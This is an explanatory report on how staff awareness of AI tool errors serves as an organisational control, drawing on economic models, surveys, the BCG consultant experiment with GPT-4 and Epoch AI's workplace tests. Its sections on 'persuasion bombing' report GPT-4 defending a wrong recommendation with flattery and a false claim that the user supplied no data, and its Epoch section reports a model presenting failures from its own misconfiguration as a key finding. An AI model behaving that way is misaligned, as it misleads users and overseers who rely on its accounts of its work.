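# How users' judgement of AI reliability shapes oversight in organisations

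## How users' awareness of AI errors can act as a control

User awareness of AI errors means what users of an AI tool know or believe about where its output is likely to be wrong. For example, a paralegal may have learned that a chatbot gets dates right but invents case names. The term also covers mistaken beliefs, such as a colleague's belief that the same chatbot gets case names right but invents dates. Many organisations now rely on this awareness when they give staff tools that draft letters, summarise files or write code. They know the tools make mistakes and count on staff to notice them before the work goes out.

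Users' awareness of AI errors can form part of an organisation's system of control, which is the set of arrangements by which it prevents, detects or corrects errors in its work. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers use an AI tool to summarise claims. A rule against using the tool on claims involving a death is a preventive control, because it stops the tool from introducing errors into those claims. Checking each summary against the file is a detective control. A procedure for reopening a claim and repaying the customer after a bad summary has led to a wrong payment is a corrective control. Awareness can contribute to any of these. A handler who knows that the tool muddles policies with several amendments can avoid using it on those files, or can check its summaries of them more carefully than usual.

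Here, "reviewer" means the person who decides whether to accept, change or reject an AI output, whatever their job title. In most offices, the reviewer is whoever asked the tool for the output.

### Too much reliance, too little, and reliance in the wrong places

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, as when a handler passes on a summary that has the wrong accident date. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output, as when the handler rewrites an accurate summary from scratch. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice despite available signs that it is wrong. For example, the handler uses the tool's date even though the police report open on the desk gives the right one. The EU's AI Act also uses the term in its rules on human oversight. Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. A handler rushing to clear forty files may never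 look at the police report, and so accept a wrong summary without any automation bias.

Irlenbusch (2026) uses narrower definitions in *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments. Under these definitions, people over-rely when they follow an AI system despite evidence that it is unreliable, and under-rely when they reject a useful one despite credible evidence that it performs well. The narrower definitions are fairer to employees, because someone who had no sign of a problem has not been careless. The wider ones are more useful for judging a control, because an error that nobody had reason to suspect still reaches the customer.

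Two further terms describe how good a person's trust is, and people often confuse them. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so that outputs given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A handler who expects one summary in ten to be wrong is well calibrated about the tool as a whole if it does get one in ten wrong. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones case by case, as when the handler reads through the summaries and picks out the bad ones.

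A handler can correctly believe that a tool gets 10% of its summaries wrong and still miss most of the errors. Suppose the handler acts on that belief by rejecting every tenth summary, whatever it contains. Out of 1,000 summaries, 100 of them wrong, the handler rejects about 10 wrong ones and 90 good ones, and lets the other 90 wrong ones through. The override rate, which is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject, is 10%, as a manager would expect from the tool's error rate. But the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct, is at most about 10%.

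A manager who knows only how often staff accept or reject AI output knows very little about whether they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Irlenbusch similarly argues that researchers cannot conclude from use, acceptance or delegation alone that people are calibrated, and must compare people's behaviour with evidence of how well the system works.

The idea of calibrating trust developed around automated systems in industrial and other work settings, where designers needed to help operators decide when to rely on the machine. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have since applied it too widely. A typical experiment varies how trustworthy the AI is and measures how much people rely on it, which only works if somebody can tell which outputs were correct. Somebody can check an accident date, but a recommendation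 about whether to enter a new market may have no right answer to compare with, or none until years later. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is a useful goal where the problem is well defined. Where reviewers cannot tell a right output from a wrong one, however, asking them to be aware of errors does not give the organisation a control.

### From suspicion to report

For awareness to stop an error, the user has to complete several steps, mostly in order. The user first has to suspect that this output, or outputs of this kind, may be wrong. The user then has to check, which takes time and often a source outside the tool. The user also has to recognise the error, and a handler who doesn't know how excess payments work can examine a wrong one without noticing. The next step is to correct the error, which can fail because the replacement may also be wrong or because the user reports the doubt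 to nobody and sends the summary anyway. The last step is to report the error so that others learn from it.

An organisation can skip the first step, suspecting an error, by requiring checks whether or not anyone is suspicious, but the other steps are hard to do without. Each step applies only to the errors that reach it from the previous one, so losses compound quickly even when users do fairly well at every step. If users suspect 80% of the errors, check 80% of those they suspect, recognise 80% of those they check and correct 80% of those they recognise, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

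Reporting an AI error alerts the next user to it, though it doesn't change what happens to the current output. If an insurer's handlers each correct the same AI error about amended policies without reporting it, the next handler won't know to look for it.

### A thousand outputs

A hypothetical example can show what awareness adds. A tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Staff have time to check 400 outputs, and they recognise 70% of the errors in those they check. For simplicity, they correct every error they recognise and never mistake a right output for a wrong one.

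If staff choose their 400 checks at random, they can expect to cover 40% of the errors, which is 20. They recognise 14 of those and miss 36 in total, including the 30 that nobody checked. Suppose instead that they know where the tool tends to fail and direct their checks there, so that the same 400 checks cover 40 of the 50 errors. They then catch 28 and miss 22. The catch rate doubles from 28% to 56%, although staff spend no more time and are no better at recognising errors. In this example, directing the checks helps more than perfect recognition would, because staff who checked at random and recognised every error they saw would still catch only 20.

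If staff are wrong about where the tool fails, they catch fewer errors than they would by choosing outputs to check at random. If they use their 400 checks on outputs that contain only 10 of the errors, they catch 7.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Outputs checked | Errors among those checked | Caught | Let through | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 50 | 400 | 20 | 14 | 36 | 28% |
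| Awareness steers the checks well | 50 | 400 | 40 | 28 | 22 | 56% |
| Awareness steers them badly | 50 | 400 | 10 | 7 | 43 | 14% |
| Better tool, fewer random checks | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 7% |

In the last row, the tool has improved and makes only 10 errors. Staff notice that it is usually right, relax, and check 100 outputs at random. Those checks cover one error on average, and about 9 of the 10 errors pass. This may not be a failure, because customers see far fewer mistakes than before. Going back to 400 random checks would catch only about two more errors, and many sensible managers would decide that this doesn't justify 300 more checks.

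The number of errors is now low almost entirely because of the tool, and staff checks contribute little. If the supplier changes the model, or staff start using it for work it handles badly, and errors rise back to 50, staff making the same 100 checks will miss about 46 of them. They may also be slow to notice the rise. With 10 errors in 1,000 items and 100 random checks, they will catch none in roughly half of batches, and they cannot tell from a batch with no catches whether the tool is perfect or merely good.

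### What checking costs the worker

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who has no biases and simply weighs effort against results. The model produces relaxed checking similar to that in the last row, so laziness or misplaced faith need not be the cause.

The worker has a task and chooses whether to do it by hand or delegate it to the AI. A worker who delegates also chooses how hard to check. No checking finds no errors. More effort finds more of them, but with diminishing returns, while the cost of further effort rises: a first look picks up the glaring mistakes cheaply, and after that the worker has to recompute the answer, consult outside sources or ask a specialist. On finding an error the worker discards the AI's answer and does the task by hand after all. That costs the full manual effort, and the manual attempt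 may fail as well. The chance that a delegated task ends up right is therefore

A + (1 − A) × F × H

where A is the chance that the AI is right, F is the chance that the worker finds the error if there is one, and H is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand.

In the paper's hypothetical example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Effort lowers the worker's payoff, but it lowers the employer's by only 30% as much. A shortcut can therefore benefit the worker and hurt the employer.

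The worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all of it. A tiny difference in skill or in the quality of the tool can therefore switch a worker completely from one way of working to another.

Beliefs matter because the worker acts on what the tool's success rate seems to be, while the results depend on what it is. Take a worker for whom the manual task costs 1 point of effort, and who is bad at checking: even full effort would find only about 17% of the AI's errors. Checking is never worth the trouble for this person, so the choice is between manual work and unchecked delegation. On the default numbers it comes out like this:

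- By hand, the worker expects 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 points.
- Delegating to a tool that is right 65% of the time gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 points, so a worker who knows the true rate does the task by hand.
- A worker who believes that the rate is 70% expects 0.70 × 8 − 0.30 × 6 = 3.8 points, and delegates.

The tool is still right only 65% of the time, so an overestimate of five percentage points leaves the worker with 3.1 points instead of 3.8 and reduces the share of tasks done correctly from 75% to 65%. The overestimate also lowers the employer's payoff from 7.2 to 4.9, below the 6.4 that the paper sets as the standard for acceptable work.

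The same overestimate does little harm when the worker is good at checking. A worker with the same manual cost, but enough skill to find two thirds of the AI's errors at full effort, delegates and checks under either belief. With a belief of 70%, the worker checks slightly less carefully and finds 58% of the errors instead of 61%, which lowers final accuracy from about 81% to 80%. On these numbers, a wrong belief does harm mostly when the worker is already poor at checking. Across the whole range of workers, Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the tool enlarges the region in which AI makes the employer worse off. Underestimating it, with a belief of 60%, leads more people to work by hand, which prevents some of the harm but also forgoes some of the benefit.

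Accuracy can fall even when workers' beliefs about the tool are correct. Suppose the tool improves from 65% to 70%. The weak checker, now rightly expecting 3.8 points, delegates without checking, and accuracy falls from the 75% of manual work to 70%, even though the tool is better. Knowing the tool's average error rate doesn't prevent this, because the worker has made no mistake. The problem is that the worker loses too little from errors or needs too much effort to find them. Huang and colleagues examine one remedy, which is to reward checking itself where the employer can observe it. In their model, this moves more workers into delegating with checks.

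How much confidence these results deserve depends on the model's assumptions. The model covers one task at a time, with a fixed AI system and a worker who calculates correctly and does not learn or tire. In the basic version, the worker knows the tool's true success rate, all tasks are equally hard, and any error found means redoing the whole task. Checking never raises a false alarm, so a worker who delegates never throws away a right answer. Huang and colleagues relax several of these assumptions in turn, and the broad pattern holds each time. If delegation itself becomes increasingly burdensome as workers delegate more, some delegate only in part and the sudden jump becomes gradual. If time is short, some workers who would have done the task by hand delegate without checking, because they have time for nothing else.

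The basic model also leaves out steering. The worker has a belief about the average output and gives every delegated output the same effort, so the model covers calibration but not discrimination. An extension lets effort vary with the difficulty of the task, but it assumes that the worker can see the difficulty, which users of AI tools often misjudge.

Huang and colleagues apply their equations to one real clinician, using 38 cases from a set of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 39.5% and took about a third less time than when working alone. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician found roughly 9% of the AI's errors. According to the model, this clinician should have ignored the AI. The example illustrates the danger,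 but it covers only one person, and Huang and colleagues present it as a way of turning data into parameters, not as evidence that the model is right.

### How often employees say they check

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 UK adults, conducted by the polling company Opinium between 16 and 22 April 2026. The survey asked the 837 workers who said they use AI how often they check or verify its output before using it, for example by looking at original sources. Fewer than half said they always (20%) or usually (24%) do, while 31% said sometimes and a quarter said rarely (15%) or never (10%).

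The survey relies on people's own accounts of how diligent they are, and "check" can mean anything from a glance to an hour of research. The answers relate to the second step of the chain but don't measure recognition. It also isn't obvious that "always" is the best answer. The survey can't show whether people who check sometimes are choosing the risky outputs, like the well-informed staff in the thousand-output example, or just checking when they have time.

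Workers often encounter errors in AI output. Some 65% of those surveyed had met at least one kind of problem in output they used; 30% reported factual errors and 18% reported made-up sources, quotes or statistics. The true share is probably higher, because people who never check the output are unlikely to notice an invented source. When asked how much trouble the problems had caused, 39% said it was moderate or serious.

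In an older international survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 66% of employees said that they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. This figure includes anyone who had ever done so, so it is consistent with the British survey, where 80% gave an answer short of "always". *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, by two of the Melbourne researchers, Lockey and Gillespie, reports that training and AI literacy (general knowledge of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to use them) are associated with more critical use and fewer errors, and that less than half of employees have had any training or policy guidance. The association doesn't show that training causes more careful use, because careful people may be more likely to attend training.

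In a companion survey of 506 business decision-makers, King's College London found that 88% were confident they had a good understanding of how their employees use AI at work. Among workers, 42% said their employer had given no clear guidance on whether to use AI at all. The decision-makers and workers did not come from the same firms, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. But the decision-makers were rating their own understanding, and the survey did not ask whether they had measured what share of errors their employees catch, for instance by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they found.

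## Consultants who could not see where GPT-4 would fail

One way to measure how many AI errors employees catch is to give them work that the tool reliably gets wrong. In 2023, researchers did this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, using OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available. About half the consultants did a series of tasks that suited GPT-4, and the rest worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It first appeared as a working paper in 2023 and was later published in the journal *Organization Science*.

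Every consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts (instructions) for it. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus and the firm told managers which consultants had finished in the top fifth.

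### Eighteen tasks that suited GPT-4

The 385 consultants in this half of the experiment imagined working for a footwear company and taking a new shoe from idea to launch. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. Graders who didn't know which consultants had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10.

The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 91% to 93% of the tasks, compared with 82% for those without AI, and reached the last one about a quarter sooner. Consultants in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

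On these tasks, consultants who changed GPT-4's drafts more tended to do worse. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, reports that for every 10% by which a final text differed from the draft, its author ranked about 17 percentile points lower. This is only a correlation, and the heavy editors may have differed from the others in other ways. But it is a warning to any firm that measures oversight by how much its staff change AI drafts, because on these tasks that measure would have tended to favour worse work.

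### The case that misled

The other 373 consultants advised Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had to recommend one in a memo, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what its figures meant. A consultant who just gave GPT-4 the instructions and the materials would get a plausible argument for the wrong brand. The researchers had tested and revised the case several times to make sure of this.

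| Group | Consultants | Right | Wrong | Share right | Average time | Average score for the written argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 109 | 20 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 84 | 35 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 125 | 75 | 50 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Because the researchers formed the groups at random, about 84% of the consultants with GPT-4 should also have been able to solve the case alone. Nothing obliged them to follow its answer. Many had the skill to recognise the error but still passed it on, so they must have failed either to suspect the answer or to check it against the interviews. In *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity*, Somers quotes Dell'Acqua's explanation that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

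Even so, most consultants with GPT-4 got the case right. If GPT-4's first answer was always wrong, the share of correct memos is also the catch rate, which was 71% with GPT-4 alone and 60% with GPT-4 and the overview. Some of the misses came from consultants who would also have failed by hand. If consultants who found the error redid the case by hand, as in the model by Huang and colleagues, and succeeded 84.5% of the time, they must have found about 84% of the errors with GPT-4 alone and 71% with GPT-4 and the overview. These figures probably overstate how well they reviewed GPT-4's answers, because some may have solved the case themselves and used GPT-4 only to write the memo.

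The quality of the written arguments is more worrying for managers who review such memos. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each memo for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, and memos written with GPT-4 scored higher whether or not they recommended the right brand. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, the average score was 5.3 without AI, and scores with GPT-4 were 1.4 to 1.8 points higher after statistical adjustment. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 therefore averaged about 7, compared with about 6 for right memos written without it, so a manager who judged memos by their arguments would have preferred the wrong ones.

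The size of this effect is uncertain because only 20 unaided consultants chose the wrong brand. The two groups also differ, because those who chose wrongly with GPT-4 include some who would have chosen correctly without it, and these consultants may be better writers.

### Why the overview did not help

The overview took about half an hour. According to Candelon and colleagues, it included a lesson on good prompting, a worked example, and a chance to practise with GPT-4 on the baseline task the consultants had just finished. Consultants who were about to do the Kleding case also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem solving, saw an example of it failing at reasoning, and were told not to rely on it heavily for such tasks.

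The warning covered the right kind of task but was general. It gave consultants a reason to doubt GPT-4's recommendation without telling them that the mistake would come from taking the spreadsheet at face value. A more specific warning would have been more useful but would have given away much of the answer. Employers usually have the same difficulty being specific, because they can only describe errors they have already seen.

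Candelon and colleagues write that the consultants with the overview did "considerably worse" than those who had GPT-4 without it, and they suggest that training may have made people overconfident. The published statistics are less conclusive. The gap between the two groups is 10.6 percentage points, with a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10 depending on which other factors the analysis controls for. If the overview made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 8 to 10 of every 100 such experiments, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. A rough calculation from the counts in the table gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from a benefit of about 1 point to a harm of about 22. The experiment is weak evidence that the overview did harm, but fairly good evidence that it didn't help much. The evidence that consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it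 is much stronger, and it holds for both groups.

The difference in working time is also reliable. Consultants with the overview finished about five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone. Overconfidence would explain this, but so would the simpler possibility that people who had learned to prompt well handed more of the work to GPT-4. The shoe tasks fit the simpler explanation, since the overview slightly raised scores there. Training that leads people to use a tool more will help when the tool is right and hurt when it is wrong. Finishing sooner doesn't prove that anyone checked less, because the consultants may have spent less time writing.

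To separate these explanations, researchers would need one group that received only the warning and another that received only the prompting lesson. This experiment combined the two in the same half-hour. The result therefore doesn't show that warnings are useless, and Candelon and colleagues say it doesn't imply that all training is ineffective.

The main limit on all these findings, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiment included only one misleading case. With 373 consultants, it measures quite precisely how people like them handle the Kleding case, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a misleading contract or sales forecast. Nor does it show how often GPT-4 misled consultants in their ordinary work, since the researchers had set out to find a case where it would. The consultants were also early in their careers, and more experienced managers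 might have done better.

### Asking GPT-4 to justify itself

Some consultants did question GPT-4's answer to the Kleding case. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, studied what happened when 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output within the conversation, for example by asking for clarification or pointing out inconsistencies. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Walsh summarises their findings in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

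GPT-4 usually responded with more arguments for its original recommendation. Its first replies added statistics and other supporting detail. When consultants pressed further, the replies included apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. One reply contained an apology for the confusion and a suggestion that the consultant had not provided any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

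These consultants doubted the answer enough to question it, which their colleagues are accused of failing to do. But they put their questions to GPT-4, which had already misread the case and could produce a fluent defence of a wrong recommendation as easily as of a right one. A convincing defence was therefore almost no evidence that the recommendation was right, whereas the interview notes could have shown whether it was.

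Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants in the study as 244, which is also the number who had GPT-4 for the Kleding case. The 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's answer by questioning it are probably a subset of these 244. If so, they make up about 30% of the group. The others may have checked the answer against the interviews, which would leave no trace in the conversation.

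Stephen Downes, a commentator on learning and technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable position. But 84.5% of the unaided consultants, choosing among three brands, picked the one that the graders considered right. That much agreement would be surprising if the materials supported several answers equally well, although people with the same training may also share assumptions.

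A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group that received neutral replies. It can therefore show what GPT-4 wrote when challenged, but not how much the persuasive style changed anyone's decision. Some consultants might have accepted the same recommendation in plainer language.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems, which they call "judge agents", to criticise the first system's output. Checking outside the chat would have worked for the Kleding case, but the consultants would have had to read the interviews properly. Using a judge agent would take less work, but it would help only if the agent didn't make the same mistake about the case.

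### Why a tool's errors are hard to learn

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where AI worsens it. The frontier is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. People normally expect a colleague who can do a hard task to manage an easier one, but this inference often fails with an AI tool. A consultant who had seen GPT-4 produce an excellent launch plan had little reason to expect it to misread a set of interviews.

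Users might still learn from experience where an AI fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people do this with an online game in *Beyond Accuracy*. Players saw objects on an assembly line and had to decide whether each was defective, which they couldn't tell by looking. An AI adviser called Marvin made a recommendation. Accepting it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if he was wrong. Players could instead press a button that gave them the correct answer but no money. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only for kinds of object on which Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Marvin's errors followed a hidden rule, such as always being wrong about small circles, and players saw the result of each decision.

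Players learned, but slowly. One player lost money on a small red circle and stopped trusting Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue ones. This player made most of their mistakes in about the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter. Players earned less when the rule had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, and when the objects had more features to track.

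Erratic errors were much harder to learn. Players still improved over time in versions where Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and right about all the others. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the others. Players barely improved, and only about half of them chose the better action even after many rounds. The best strategy had not changed, because accepting Marvin's advice on the other objects still earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). But players who followed it sometimes lost 16 cents, and they could not easily tell whether the strategy was wrong or they had been unlucky.

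The game made learning easier than it is in most offices, because players received immediate feedback and had only a few features to consider. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't really trying, which probably makes the results look better. But the players knew nothing about the objects, while a consultant knows a lot about business and can sometimes spot a wrong answer without having learned anything about the tool.

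Errors can also follow a rule and still look random to the user. Bansal and colleagues point out that this happens when the person can't see the features that make the difference for the AI. In the Kleding case, GPT-4 went wrong because the interviews changed the meaning of the figures. But a consultant could discover this only by reading the interviews closely, and by then they had done most of the work of solving the case. A rule such as "be careful when the interviews contradict the spreadsheet" is therefore true of GPT-4 but saves consultants almost no checking.

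### Extending one success to other tasks

No one can try a tool on every task, so users have to infer how it will do elsewhere from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logical puzzles.

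For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make followed consistent patterns, and a computer model could partly predict from the text of the questions whether an estimate would change. Vafa and colleagues used these predicted beliefs to work out which questions people would give to various AI models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the chosen questions than less capable ones, because a few good answers had led people to expect too much.

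An example from the paper shows how this can happen. One model can do only arithmetic. A better model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the weaker model learns its limits and gives it only arithmetic. When the same user sees the better model succeed at multivariable calculus, they give it all three kinds of problem. With 100 problems of each kind, the weaker model gets all 100 of its problems right. The better model gets 200 of its 300 right, and the user doesn't expect the other 100 answers to be wrong.

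These results concern first impressions. The participants saw one answer at a time and never worked with a tool for weeks. The comparison between AI models relied on predicted choices. Longer use might correct some of the mistakes if users find out when they were wrong.

### When the model changes

Even well-learned knowledge of a tool can go out of date when the supplier updates it. Bansal and colleagues, describing their related work on updates, report that a more accurate model can make the person and the AI perform worse together if it makes new errors where users have learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper on the same problem, argues that updates should remain compatible with users' expectations. The researchers measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

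Suppose an insurer's tool gets 100 of 1,000 claim summaries wrong, all of them on amended policies. The claims handlers know this, so they check only the summaries of amended policies and catch 70% of the errors, missing 30. An update then halves the number of errors to 50, but only 10 of these are on amended policies. The handlers, unaware of the change, catch 7 of those 10 and miss the other 3, along with all 40 errors elsewhere, so 43 errors now get through instead of 30. The update still looks highly compatible by the researchers' measure, because the new version gets right 860 of the 900 summaries that the old version got right.

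The consulting experiment is out of date in this respect, because the consultants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. Current models are far more capable and would probably solve the Kleding case, so its result is no longer a good guide to which tasks AI gets wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on many clearly defined tasks but that its abilities remain uneven, with weaknesses in areas such as long tasks and calibration. Capable people may still accept a well-argued wrong answer that most of them could have avoided, as the consultants did in 2023.

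*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI tool's uneven abilities. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw the tool attempt to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

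People bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. This drop is small compared with the bids of 45, 35 and 25 cents that someone would have made if they expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about the average payout. But participants had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 cents for simple diagrams and 25 for complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

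The participants therefore responded to how often the tool failed, but the kind of diagram it failed on had no clear effect on their overall willingness to use it. Average bids can't show whether participants learned which diagrams to avoid. The researchers also produced the errors deliberately, so the experiment can't show whether a current model would mislead consultants as GPT-4 did.

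## Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work

Staff can only target their checks of an AI tool's work if somebody has found out where the tool makes errors. In the consulting experiment, the researchers knew because they had built the misleading case themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, looked for weak points by giving AI models the tasks its own employees do and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong (2026) reports the round of tests published in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

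That round covered six models, none of which met the standard for employees on any task. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. On the staff's tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, so a manager choosing between them by the index would have missed the 17-point gap.

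### Grading a model like an employee

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho proposed testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the test as models improve. Ho tried it on his own job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch then extended the test to other staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, published in October. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. People graded each result against a rubric, a list of requirements for acceptable work, and the score was the share of requirements met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

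Such a score measures the share of requirements a model's work meets, not how often the work is acceptable. If a report has to meet ten requirements and a model's reports always meet eight, the score is 80% but none of the reports is acceptable. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those outputs had a person submitted them. They add that the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

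For a reviewer, the failures are more useful than the score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would see a surprising result backed by real data, and would have to check the experiment's settings to find the mistake. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake when it designed a graphic in Epoch's style and crammed too much information into one chart.

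In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for the "judge agents" that the persuasion researchers recommended, at least where the judge is the same model that did the work.

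Epoch staff who know all this can better choose what to check. They can examine the set-up whenever a model reports an odd result, and ask what the model left out of its summary. They can also check some work less closely. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

The October round covered only five categories of task, so an unusual result in one of them could move the average a lot. Some of the grading also depends on a person's judgement, such as whether a chart is too cluttered. A law firm would learn little from knowing which model plans Epoch's research better, but it could apply the same method to contracts, using its own partners' standards.

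### What benchmark scores leave out

Epoch's index merges many benchmarks into one scale, so two models can get the same score despite quite different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the previous generation of models, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A software team that chose by overall score would have picked the model that was worse at software engineering.

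Breaking the index down by field solves that problem but not Epoch's, because no benchmark covers planning a research project the way Epoch wants. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. This may explain the 17-point gap in November, although with so few tasks, some of it could be chance.

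Benchmarks can also hide how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then estimated how often it would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, or 16 right answers out of 16.

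| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. A model that gets 23 of its 24 tries at a group right earns only a third of the credit for that group, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries out of six avoid the one mistake. Whether such strictness is reasonable depends on the job. Someone who asks a tool for one idea can tolerate a mistake, but an insurer that uses it to read policy numbers off scanned forms all day needs it to be right every time.

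GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by almost 19 points on Humanity's First Exam but lost to it by 17 on Epoch's work. The two tests involve different tasks. The exam consists of short questions, more than half of them with images, which the models answered without tools. Fable 5.2 also refused to answer 0.6% of the time, which lowered its score by 2.5 points. Which model is more reliable for an organisation therefore depends on the task.

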